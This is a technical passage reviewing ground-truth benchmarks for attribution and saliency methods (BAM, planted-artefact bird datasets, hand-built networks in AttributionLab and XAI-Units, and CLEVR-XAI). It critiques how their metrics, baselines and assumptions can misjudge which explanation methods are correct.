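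The figures also show how the gradient could do well on IDR and IIR in BAM but poorly on MCS. In eBAM, it gives the object the lowest score of all five methods for the ResNet-50 scene classifier. Its MCS is low because it also gives the object a low score for the object classifier, not because of false positives. Gradient maps are noisy and only some of the pixels on the object are bright, so the average over the whole region is small.

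Averaging over a region also penalizes outlines. A method could mark the edge of a dog very clearly and still score low, because most of the dog's pixels lie inside the edge. A Grad-CAM blob covers the whole dog and scores high. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that researchers apply different methods at different layers of a network, which skews the comparison, so it evaluates all of them at the same layers. BAM compares Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer with Integrated Gradients at the pixels, so some of the difference between their scores may come from the layer.

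The correlations in the commonality series are better evidence for Grad-CAM than its high MCS because, unlike MCS, a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of a method's scores. But the series has little more than two levels of importance, so the correlations can't show that Grad-CAM detects finer differences.

The sign of the dog's influence also matters in any rerun of the series that uses the released pictures of dogs in bedrooms. For the network at $k = 0.1$, a dog is evidence against "bedroom", so a correct map of the evidence for "bedroom" would not highlight the dog, even though this network relies on dogs more than most of the others do.

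eBAM confirmed the gradient's good result on IDR. Grad-CAM did less well than it had on BAM, and its rank differed between the two networks. CEBP, which had the best MCR for both networks, did poorly on IDR. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* also reports that rankings changed with the settings used, even for the same network design and the same metric.

### Dropping the negative scores

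Yang and Kim discard negative scores because they are interested in false positives, but a negative score means different things in different methods. In Integrated Gradients, it means the pixel counted against the class. In a plain gradient map, it means making the pixel darker would raise the class score. The network may be just as sensitive to this pixel as to one with a positive gradient, so discarding its score removes part of what the gradient measures. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero as its last step, so the rule doesn't affect it.

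The rule that sets negative scores to 0 can let a method pass IDR even when the test wrongly assumes that the pasted object matters less than what it covers. Suppose a pasted dog lowers the score for "bedroom" by 2, while the wall behind it had raised the score by 0.1. The dog had the larger effect. A method that correctly gives the dog −2 passes, because the −2 becomes 0, which is less than 0.1. A method that shows only the size of each effect would fail for correctly giving the dog the larger score. IDR therefore measures whether a map shows less support for the class in the object's region, not whether it shows less importance there.

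The premise also limits the score that a perfect method could reach. The classifier was more confident without the object for only 86.7% of the correctly classified images (79.5% in the paper's table). If a perfect method got all of those images right and half of the others by luck, its IDR would be about 93%, or 90% on the lower figure, so a gap of a few points between two methods near the top would mean little.

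Rescaling can also change a result when a region's raw score stays the same. For example, if a region's raw average is 2 with and without the dog, but the score that sets the top of the scale rises from 4 to 5 when the dog is added, the region's rescaled average falls from 0.5 to 0.4. This pair of images would pass IDR and fail IIR.

### A threshold chosen by eye

Yang and Kim chose the 10% threshold for IIR by looking at maps. The first version of the paper says that changes above 10% were visible in "most methods", while the revision says "some methods" and suggests calibrating the threshold with human subjects. Yang and Kim also computed the average relative change, which needs no threshold, and got roughly the same ranking, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of 10%, although the figure of 80% failures does.

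Both measures divide by the region's original score, which is harder to defend if the aim is to count visible changes. A rise from 0.02 to 0.023 fails because it is 15%, though no reader would see it, while a rise from 0.80 to 0.87 is more than twenty times as large but passes because it is only about 9%. Methods with mostly dark maps could fail often for this reason. This can't fully explain the results, though, because the gradient did well and its maps are also dark.

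The formula also counts a fall in the score as a failure. Yang and Kim call 1 − IIR a false positive rate, but a method that lowers the region's score when the dog appears isn't highlighting the dog.

### The same output for different reasons

The hardest problem for IIR is that a dog may influence the network even when it leaves the output unchanged. Its ears might raise the score for "bamboo forest" while its legs lower it by the same amount. The total effect would be zero, but a correct map would mark both parts because the network used both. Once the negative attributions are removed, only the ears remain, the region's average rises, and IIR records a false positive.

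A model with two inputs shows that this can decide the ranking of methods. Its output is the first input minus the second, so it is 0 when both inputs are 1 and also when both are 3. In both cases, the gradient is 1 for the first input and −1 for the second. Gradient × Input gives 1 and −1 in the first case and 3 and −3 in the second, which is exactly what each input added to the output. Without the negative scores, and before any rescaling, the gradient's result stays at 1 and passes IIR, while that of Gradient × Input rises from 1 to 3 and fails. The gradient of any linear model is the same for every picture, so it would get an IIR of 100% on such a model.

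The gradient's good result on BAM wasn't guaranteed, because real networks aren't linear and two images with the same output can have quite different gradients. But the gradient and the methods that multiply by pixel values may score differently partly because they measure different things. When adding the dog barely changes the output, the sum of the scores in an Integrated Gradients map barely changes too. If the dog's region of the map still gets brighter, then, leaving aside the effects of rescaling, either score has moved there from elsewhere in the image or positive and negative scores have grown together.

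The tuned dog is also unlike anything in the network's training data, which for this test contained only bare scenes. Yang and Kim say that BAM evaluates methods on in-distribution inputs, which is true for MCS. For IIR, they control the network's output on the unfamiliar image but not its gradients, which may be erratic, so a map that changes could be reflecting those gradients correctly.

*XAI-Units* pairs datasets with models whose internal mechanisms are known, including some in which features cancel each other out, so the expected score for each feature is clear. BAM's networks could be partially checked for cancellation by covering half of the tuned dog with the original scenery and running the network again. If the class scores change, the halves of the dog had been offsetting each other, and a map that highlights the dog may be right.

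## How can one be sure that the model uses the planted feature?

A network can reach full accuracy without using a planted feature if something else in the image predicts the label equally well. A correct saliency map would then not highlight the planted feature, and a benchmark built on the assumption that the network uses it would count the map as wrong. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to BAM and to a similar test from 2020. They make all the other cues unreliable, so that no network can be accurate without the planted one. Other researchers set the network's weights by hand instead of training it.

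### A cue that the network can ignore

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the problem with a dataset of only two images. One contains a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other contains a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. Either object is enough to tell the images apart, and a network trained on the pair classified both correctly. When tested on each object separately, the network classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central objects, no better than guessing. A benchmark that counted the central object as ground truth would have penalised a correct attribution map of this network.

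The central object may still have affected the score when both were present, so Zhang and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the network completely ignored it. But the example shows that an experimenter can't tell from perfect accuracy on designed data which of the designed features the network uses. Many models can be equally accurate while using different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

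In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network also classified 97% of skies and bamboo forests correctly when they contained no animal, so it had learned to use the background. Adebayo and colleagues therefore treated a mask that gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal as the correct attribution map, but the 97% accuracy doesn't show that the network ignored the animal when one was present.

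Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, but also on animals alone. The 97% result shows that a network can do without the animal, not that it ignores the animal when both are present. Zhou and colleagues' result doesn't prove that a network uses the animal when a background is available, either. Because the correct map is unknown, the plain mask can't serve as ground truth.

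The scores from the 2020 test are also less informative than they look. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar 15 methods' maps were to the correct map, on a scale where 1 means identical. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the plain mask, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08, probably because their maps have a few bright points while the mask is evenly bright. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a weighted mask, which is the plain mask multiplied by the method's own map of the bare background. A high score against the weighted mask therefore mainly shows that adding an animal left the rest of the map unchanged, and an edge detector would do just as well outside the animal without using the network.

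Zhou and colleagues add that a map that highlights only the background still shows the dog's outline. A dog-shaped hole in the bamboo is strong evidence that the picture contains a dog, so a map that highlights everything except the dog might come from a network that recognises dogs by their outline.

### What the objection means for BAM

Zhou and colleagues argue that a scene classifier could always rely on the scene alone, no matter how well a pasted dog predicts the label. They also object that Yang and Kim checked their networks on out-of-distribution images.

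Neither argument seriously weakens the comparison between BAM's object classifier and scene classifier. BAM's objects and scenes are independent, so neither classifier could be accurate without using its target, however it behaves on unfamiliar images. However, a network could learn to recognise nine of the ten objects and answer with the tenth whenever it finds none of them. Its attribution maps for the tenth object could then correctly be faint, but this would affect at most one class in ten.

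The dog series is more open to the objection, because even the networks that relied on the dog still recognised most bamboo forests without it. Zhou and colleagues describe this situation, in which a feature predicts the label but the network can also use something else. The objection undermines the idea that $k$ sets the importance of the dog, but it doesn't undermine the measured difference between networks that need the dog and networks that don't, because Yang and Kim compared the attribution scores with measured drops in accuracy. Those drops were measured on unfamiliar images, though, since none of these networks had seen a bamboo forest without a dog in training.

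### Making every other cue unreliable

Zhou and colleagues change the labels before they change the images. Suppose the task is to tell common terns from Forster's terns, two similar seabirds. Each photograph keeps its correct label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the wrong one. If $r = 0.8$, a network that recognises every bird perfectly will agree with the new labels only 80% of the time. If $r = 0.2$, it can do equally well by always naming the other species. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, and nothing in the photograph helps. In general, a network that uses only the original photograph has an expected accuracy on new images of at most

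$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r).$$

Zhou and colleagues then change the images according to their new labels, for instance by printing a watermark on every image now labelled "common tern" and on no others. The watermark predicts the new label perfectly, so a network can now reach 100% accuracy, but it can only exceed $p^*$ by using the watermark. They can therefore check from the network's accuracy whether it uses the watermark, rather than assume that it does. Similarly, a network could reach at most 10% accuracy on BAM's object labels from the scenes alone.

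With a finite number of test images, a network could exceed the ceiling by luck. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images for each pair of species. At $r = 0.5$, the probability that a network without access to the watermark gets at least 190 of them right is

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{200}\approx 1.5\times10^{-44}.$$

Luck therefore cannot explain 95% accuracy. The guarantee gets weaker as $r$ rises. At $r = 0.9$, a network that recognised every bird and never used the watermark would still get at least 190 right about 0.8% of the time. At $r = 1$, such a network could reach 100%, so accuracy cannot show whether a network uses the watermark.

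### Where the map should be bright

A manipulation's effective region is the set of pixels it changes. A network may also use the absence of a manipulation, so Zhou and colleagues score maps on the joint effective region, which is the union of the effective regions of all manipulations in the dataset. In their example, a watermark appears at the top of positive images and at the bottom of negative ones. A network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative whenever the watermark is missing there. A correct map for a negative image would then highlight the empty top edge, but a benchmark that checked only the watermark at the bottom would score that map as wrong.

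The test is informative only if the joint effective region is small. If BAM's dog could appear anywhere in the picture, that region would cover almost the whole picture and every map would pass. Zhou and colleagues kept their watermark inside a fixed rectangle and counted the whole rectangle as the joint effective region.

They are confident that nothing outside the region can contribute to the high accuracy when $r = 0.5$. Nothing outside it can do so on its own, but the surroundings may help a network detect the manipulation. For example, one of their manipulations darkens the centre of the photograph. A network could detect this by comparing the centre with the edges, and a correct map would then include some of the edges. A watermark is safer because the network can recognise it from its own pixels.

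### Bird photographs with planted artefacts

Zhou and colleagues used eight species in four easily confused pairs, with 1,200 Flickr photographs of each species. They trained ResNet-34s, which are smaller than BAM's ResNet-50, from random weights instead of weights pretrained on ImageNet. Besides adding a watermark or darkening the centre, they manipulated images by blurring the border, shifting the colours in a stripe or replacing random pixels in a stripe. All five manipulations resemble accidents that can happen when people collect images.

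For the main experiment they trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random manipulation. The labels were completely random ($r = 0.5$), and only the positive images had the manipulation. In 70% of the runs, the network was more than 95% accurate, and Zhou and colleagues scored the maps of those networks by the share of attribution inside the joint effective region $F$:

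$$\mathrm{share}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. Taking absolute values keeps the negative scores that BAM discards, and a share doesn't depend on the scale of the method's scores. If the networks relied only on the region, the share should be close to 100% whatever the region's size. A random map would give the region a share equal to its area.

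None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Pixels inside the region therefore scored, on average, a little over three times as high as pixels outside it. That is clearly better than chance, but a user who didn't know about the artefact would still see almost a third of the attribution elsewhere. Results also varied a lot between manipulations, so someone looking for an unknown artefact couldn't tell how far to trust the map.

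The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects watermarks and outputs "negative" by default when it finds none. LIME can change the answer by hiding a watermark, but hiding parts of an unmarked image doesn't create a watermark. An attribution map for a negative answer may therefore mislead people about the reason for it.

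Three further checks gave similar results:

- **Accuracy during training.** As a network's accuracy rises above 50%, it must rely more on the manipulation, so the region's share should grow. SHAP showed a steady increase for watermarks. The other combinations of method and manipulation gave weak or noisy trends.
- **Visibility.** Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each manipulation was without changing its region, for instance by printing the watermark in letters from 7 to 15 pixels high. If the network uses the watermark anyway, its visibility shouldn't matter. SHAP gave more visible watermarks a larger share, and the other methods showed no consistent trend. SHAP's improvement is not good news, because people most need help with the artefacts they can't easily see.
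- **Competing cues.** They trained 120 networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1, so that the bird became an increasingly reliable cue.

A separate experiment on beer reviews tested attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text. The networks could tell positive from negative reviews only by whether the articles were "the" or "a", yet these words made up 7.9% of the text and received just 8.6% of the attention.

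### How much credit the watermark deserves

When $r$ is above 0.5, both the bird and the watermark predict the label, and it is no longer obvious how to divide the credit. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, applied to the network's accuracy. Let $M$ be the pixels in the manipulated region, $O$ the other pixels, and $a$ the expected accuracy when only certain pixels are available. The watermark's value is its average contribution over the two orders in which $M$ and $O$ can be added:

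$$v(M)=\tfrac12\big[a(M)-a(\varnothing)+a(M\cup O)-a(O)\big].$$

With nothing available, accuracy is 0.5. With everything available it is $p$, the network's normal accuracy. Zhou and colleagues show that under their definition it is also $p$ with only the watermark region, because the watermark determines the label. With only the other pixels it is at most $r$. Substituting these values gives

$$v(M)\ge\tfrac12\,(2p-r-0.5).$$

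The values of $M$ and $O$ add up to $p-0.5$, the total gain in accuracy. Dividing by this total gives the watermark's share of the credit:

$$\frac{v(M)}{v(M)+v(O)}\ \ge\ \frac{2p-r-0.5}{2p-1}.$$

For a near-perfect network, $p\approx1$ and the bound becomes $1.5-r$. The watermark should get all the credit at $r=0.5$, at least 70% at $r=0.8$, and at least half at $r=1$.

SHAP's share for watermarks fell clearly as $r$ rose. The gradient also followed the predicted range for watermarks, but only on watermarked images. Neither method showed this pattern for the other manipulations, even though SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values. Zhou and colleagues also expected less attribution to the manipulation when the two birds looked very different, such as a tern and a crow. The network could then make better use of the bird, they reasoned, but they found no clear difference.

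However, a map that breaks the bound isn't necessarily wrong. To calculate the accuracy with only the watermark, Zhou and colleagues compare the network's answer on one image with the label of another image that has the same pixels in the region. If all the images with a watermark are positive, any correct answer on one of them also fits all the others. The watermark therefore appears to support full accuracy even if the network never uses it. At $r=1$, the map for a perfect network that looked only at the bird would have to give half the credit to the watermark. This brings back the problem that the changed labels had solved, because the bound counts what the data contain as something the network uses. Zhou and colleagues call this implication counter-intuitive and leave open whether the definition is reasonable. The bound also doesn't match SHAP, because it divides accuracy over many images,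 while SHAP divides the output for a single image.

The experiments at $r=0.5$ are much stronger evidence than the comparison with this bound. Based on them, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a network that must use a known feature and testing an attribution method on it before applying the method to the network of interest. This helps only with features that someone has thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) makes the same criticism of the 2020 bird-and-dog test, which assumed that the misleading cue was known in advance, although unexpected cues are harder to find.

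### Writing the network by hand

Training always leaves some doubt about what a network has learned. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by choosing all the weights themselves. Their main network takes an image with patches of several colours on a uniform background and outputs the patch colour that covers the most pixels.

It starts by checking each pixel's red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Two ReLUs inside a third give a unit that outputs 1 if a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise:

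$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big).$$

Subtracting one such unit from another gives a unit $I_N$ that outputs 1 only if $x$ is exactly $N$. To detect the orange with values 255, 127 and 0, the network adds three of these and subtracts 2:

$$C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(\text{red})+I_{127}(\text{green})+I_{0}(\text{blue})-2\big).$$

The right orange gives $1+1+1-2=1$. If the green value is 128, the sum is $1+0+1-2=0$. Further convolutional layers count the pixels of each colour, and a final step, softmax, turns the counts into probabilities that add up to 1. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights.

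Every pixel in a patch of the winning colour should therefore count for the answer, pixels in patches of another colour should count against it, and background pixels should not count at all. Zhang and colleagues treat all patch pixels as equally important, which is exactly true for the counts but less clearly so for the probabilities. If the counts enter the softmax unscaled, a lead of 50 pixels brings the winner's probability within $10^{-21}$ of 1, so removing one pixel barely changes it.

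They score a map by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the total attribution that lies on relevant pixels. Recall is the average score of the relevant pixels after rescaling the map so that scores lie between −1 and 1. The $F_1$ score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

and a method passes if it reaches 0.5. As with BAM's contrast score, the brightness of a map affects the result. A map could have all its attribution on the right pixels and still fail if a few of them were so bright that the average came to 0.2, since $F_1$ would then be 0.33.

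A method that fails on one network doesn't always work on networks of that kind, but a method that passes may still fail on others. Zhang and colleagues found that several methods passed only under certain conditions.

DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP that traces differences from a reference input back through the layers, passed when the signs of the scores were ignored. It failed when positive or negative scores were tested separately, so it found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. LIME's result depended on how the image was divided into patches: it failed with one standard algorithm, reached 0.5 but not 0.6 with another, and passed at both levels with Segment Anything (SAM), a neural network trained to outline objects.

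Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the image's true background, a very dark grey (RGB 20, 20, 20). Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output, behaved the same way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding the right baseline is more urgent than inventing new methods.

The passing results are weak evidence about the methods, though. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so if the baseline equals the background, every background pixel scores zero, whatever the network does. Covering a patch of background with the same background also changes nothing. Both methods thus get the background right because they are given its colour. A natural photograph has no single background colour that could be used this way.

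Grad-CAM passed a test restricted to pixels that support the answer. Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct map for this test because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. Grad-CAM still lost precision when it enlarged its small grid to the size of the image.

### Testing the deletion tests

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the correct maps, they could also check the deletion tests that many researchers use on ordinary networks. They ranked the attribution methods by agreement with the correct maps, then by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N repeatedly changes pixels in the image, choosing a new random set of $N$ pixels each time, and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of those pixels' scores.

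They did this for two versions of the network. One responds only to the colours it was built for. In the other, any unfamiliar colour activates extra units with random connections to the counting layers, which imitates the erratic behaviour of a trained network on unfamiliar images. The table gives the correlation between each test's ranking and the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

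| Test | Network that ignores unfamiliar colours | Network that is erratic on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Erratic responses made every test less reliable, and insertion results had almost no remaining relation to the true ranking. This supports the long-held suspicion that out-of-distribution images distort deletion tests. The size of the effect depends on how Zhang and colleagues connected the extra units, so the figures can't be applied directly to trained networks. Insertion also did fairly poorly with the well-behaved network, which suggests that unfamiliar images only partly explain its poor results.

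Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. A unit that responds to one exact shade and switches off if a colour value changes by 1 is particularly unusual. It may make methods that use gradients perform worse than they would on an ordinary network.

### Small networks with one peculiarity each

*XAI-Units* applies the idea to simpler networks, most of which take ten numbers as input instead of an image. Each network is built to show one kind of behaviour. The simplest computes a weighted sum, and almost every method explained it perfectly. In another, some inputs cancel others, as a fever-reducing drug might make a normal temperature uninformative about a patient's health. In a third, the weight of one input depends on the value of another.

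One of these networks exposed a bug in Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods. Some of the network's inputs add the same amount to every class score. They cancel out in the softmax and can't affect the predicted probabilities, so a correct method should give them zero. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, the method on which DeepSHAP builds, had an average error of 62.9 because it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Applying the method to the raw class scores reduced the error to 0.99, and adding the normalisation there reduced it to zero. On a trained network, the bug would have been hard to separate from uncertainty about what the network had learned. DeepLIFT's error on the trained version was only 0.002, so that test would have missed the bug.

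*XAI-Units* also includes images of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, but with trained networks instead of hand-built ones. In one set, the background is unrelated to the label. For a convolutional network, Integrated Gradients placed 95% of its attribution on the object, including a three-pixel margin to capture its outline. For a vision transformer, in which every part of the image can exchange information with every other part, it placed only 68% there. The transformer may have used more of the background, as *XAI-Units* suggests, or the maps may have been less accurate. With a hand-built network, we would know whether it used the background.

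### A known network can have more than one correct map

Even complete knowledge of a network doesn't determine what its attribution scores should be. Take a network with a single input $x$ that computes

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x=2$, a tiny change in $x$ has no effect, so the gradient is 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 passes through the rising part on its way to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which gives

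$$(2-0)\int_0^1 f'(2t)\,dt = 2\times\tfrac12 = 1.$$

Integrated Gradients was designed to handle this kind of saturation, and many people would say that 1 is the better answer because the output would be 0 without $x$. But with a baseline of 1, Integrated Gradients also gives 0, since the output is the same at 1 as at 2. All three scores are correct, but they measure different things: the effect of a small change in $x$, the effect of $x$ being 2 instead of 0, and the effect of $x$ being 2 instead of 1.

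With two inputs, the order of removal matters too. Suppose a network outputs $x$ when a switch is off and $2x$ when it is on. If $x$ is 3 and the switch is on, the output is 6. *XAI-Units* removes $x$ first. The output falls from 6 to 0, and turning off the switch afterwards changes nothing, so $x$ gets 6 and the switch gets 0. Turning off the switch first lowers the output from 6 to 3, and removing $x$ then lowers it to 0, so each gets 3. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 4.5 to $x$ and 1.5 to the switch. The benchmark counts this as an error, although it also describes the network accurately.

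For inputs that cancel each other, *XAI-Units* uses the opposite order and removes the cancelling input first. If one input is worth 1 and another cancels it, the official scores are 1 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 0 to both, because the gradient is zero all the way from the baseline. The exact Shapley values are ½ and −½, so their squared error is a quarter of that of Integrated Gradients. The measured ratio is 0.31, with errors of 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling and 0.175 for Integrated Gradients. Most of the sampling method's error probably comes from the choice of order rather than from mistakes about the network.

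KernelSHAP, which estimates the same Shapley values by fitting a linear model, had a much larger error of 0.470. The more likely cause is too few samples, since with enough samples both methods should arrive at the same values even for a nonlinear network. *XAI-Units* instead attributes the error to the linear model's failure to capture such a network. Having too few samples causes a real fault in the estimate, but a single error score doesn't distinguish this fault from a disagreement over the order of removal.

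*XAI-Units* offers no official scores for general logical formulas because choosing a baseline for them is hard. The baseline is also a problem in one test that does have official scores. This test contains inputs for which 0 is a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of zero, and the paper states that methods should ideally give these inputs a non-zero score. But the printed formula defines the correct score by setting the input to 0, so an input that is already 0 always gets a score of 0.

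A benchmark with hand-built networks can therefore catch a method that gives credit to an input with no effect, as DeepLIFT did in Captum. Where inputs interact, it can only check whether scores match a chosen definition, and even a score that does may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad group of methods including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, one can't in general conclude from a positive score that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a score of zero that changing the feature would have no effect. In the example with one input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ a score of 1, yet raising $x$ from 2 to 3 doesn't change the output.

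## What can be tested when a rendered scene shows which objects matter?

The workings of hand-built networks are fully known, but these networks are small and behave differently from trained ones. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) trained an ordinary network to answer questions about computer-rendered scenes. The answer to "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" depends on one object among several, and the rendering software records which pixels belong to it.

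CLEVR-XAI extends CLEVR, an older collection of rendered scenes for testing whether networks can reason about pictures. Each scene contains 3 to 10 cubes, balls and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The objects have eight possible colours, two sizes and two materials, metal and rubber, and often partly hide one another. The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones. The network learns from the original CLEVR images, so the new ones are used only for testing.

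CLEVR-XAI has several questions for each picture, so a good method should produce a different map when the question changes. An edge detector would produce the same map for every question. The test images are also of the same kind as the training images, so CLEVR-XAI avoids the out-of-distribution problem of the deletion tests.

### From a question to a mask

CLEVR stores every question as a short program, with steps such as "select the metal objects" or "count". Arras and colleagues run this program to find the relevant objects. They then locate those objects' pixels by rendering the scene a second time with the lights off and each object in its own flat colour.

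A simple question concerns a single object, so it is clear what the mask should cover. For complex questions, Arras and colleagues say there is no unique way to define the relevant objects, and they provide several masks. In one example, the program selects the metal objects, then the balls among them, which leaves one small brown ball. It then looks for other objects of the same size. The table shows what each type of mask contains and how much of the picture it covers on average.

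| Mask | Contents in the example | Average share of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Single object (simple questions) | the tiny cyan sphere | 2.6% |
| Unique | the brown ball | 5.1% |
| Unique first-non-empty | the ball and the three other small objects | 6.4% |
| Union | the same, plus a large metal cylinder | 12.0% |
| All objects | every object in the scene | 16.2% |

The unique mask contains each object that the program has to identify as the only one of its kind. The next mask adds the last set of objects found before the answer, and the union adds everything selected at any step. The large cylinder is in the union only because the program selects metal objects before it selects balls. If it selected balls first, the union would contain any rubber balls instead of the cylinder, and the answer would be the same. A network may use either order or neither, so the union mask describes one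 way to answer the question, which may not be the network's.

### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

Arras and colleagues propose two metrics. Let $R_i\ge 0$ be the score of pixel $i$, $G$ the mask, $K$ the number of pixels in the mask, and $T_K$ the $K$ highest-scoring pixels in the picture. Then

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}R_i}{\sum_i R_i},\qquad \text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|T_K\cap G|}{K}.$$

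Mass accuracy is the share of the attribution that lies inside the mask, which Zhou and colleagues also measured for their planted artefacts. Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and the mask covers 500 of them. If 60% of a map's total score lies inside the mask, its mass accuracy is 0.6. If 350 of its 500 highest-scoring pixels lie inside, its rank accuracy is 0.7. A random map would score about 0.05 on both metrics, because the mask covers 5% of the picture.

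Mass accuracy does not require a map to fill the whole object, but rank accuracy does, although Arras and colleagues say that neither does. Suppose a network uses only 100 of an object's 500 pixels, and a correct map puts nearly all its attribution on those 100, with faint random noise everywhere else. Its mass accuracy is close to 1. But the other 400 pixels in the top 500 are random, and only about 16 of them lie on the object, so its rank accuracy is about 0.23. However, a few extremely bright pixels outside the mask can greatly lower mass accuracy while hardly affecting rank accuracy.

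### Scores on the Relation Network

The tested model is a Relation Network. Four convolutional layers reduce the picture to a 7 × 7 grid, and a separate part turns the question into a list of numbers. The network combines every pair of grid cells with the question, adds up the results and chooses one of 28 answers. It correctly answers 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones. Like Yang and Kim, Arras and colleagues score only the maps for correct answers.

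Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the answer's score back through the network layer by layer. In the version that did best, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2, 1 and −1, it passes back 4, 2 and 0. Excitation Backpropagation uses this rule in every layer, so Arras and colleagues count it as a form of LRP, which is why their ten methods fill eleven rows. Deconvnet resembles Guided Backpropagation, but it also sends values back through units that were inactive for the picture.

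The table gives average scores on simple questions. "Large target" means an object covering at least 1,000 pixels of a 128 × 128 image.

| Method | Mass, single object | Rank, single object | Mass, large target | Rank, large target | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
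| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

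A random map would get about 0.03 in the first two columns and 0.16 in the last, so every method does better than chance. The coarse grid again limits Grad-CAM, because one cell covers about 330 pixels, while a small object covers only 189 on average. On large targets, its rank accuracy matches the gradient's. Grad-CAM also gives each pattern detector one weight for the whole picture, so a detector that responds to metal probably highlights every metal object, including those the question isn't about.

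### Disagreement with earlier tests

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do fairly well on the rendered scenes, although they failed the weight-randomisation test. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed that test but do poorly on the scenes. Remove and Retrain, another earlier test, had ranked Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation no higher than random. Arras and colleagues also disagree with Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, who found that LRP and Guided Backpropagation maps barely depend on a network's later layers. Arras and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests went wrong because they changed the model or the data.

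The scores show that Guided Backpropagation's maps depend on the question, so at least in this network the method does more than trace edges. The target makes up about 16% of the object pixels in a scene. A map that traced the edges of every object would therefore put roughly that share of its object attribution on the target, but Guided Backpropagation puts about 80% there (0.58 out of 0.72). This doesn't refute the randomisation result, which came from a different network and concerned how maps change with the weights.

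Whether Guided Backpropagation beats the gradient also depends on target size. For large targets, the gradient has higher mass accuracy (0.82 against 0.76), although Guided Backpropagation still has higher rank accuracy. All these scores come from a single network. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ran deletion tests on eight methods with six network designs and four datasets. They found that the rankings could differ widely between settings and were consistent mainly between stages of the same training run.

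### Pooling and tuning

Most methods give each pixel separate scores for red, green and blue, which the experimenter has to combine into one. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of doing this, which they call pooling, and report the best result for each method and metric. Taking the largest score regardless of sign worked best for rank accuracy, while squaring the scores and adding them up, sometimes after dropping the negative ones, worked best for mass accuracy.

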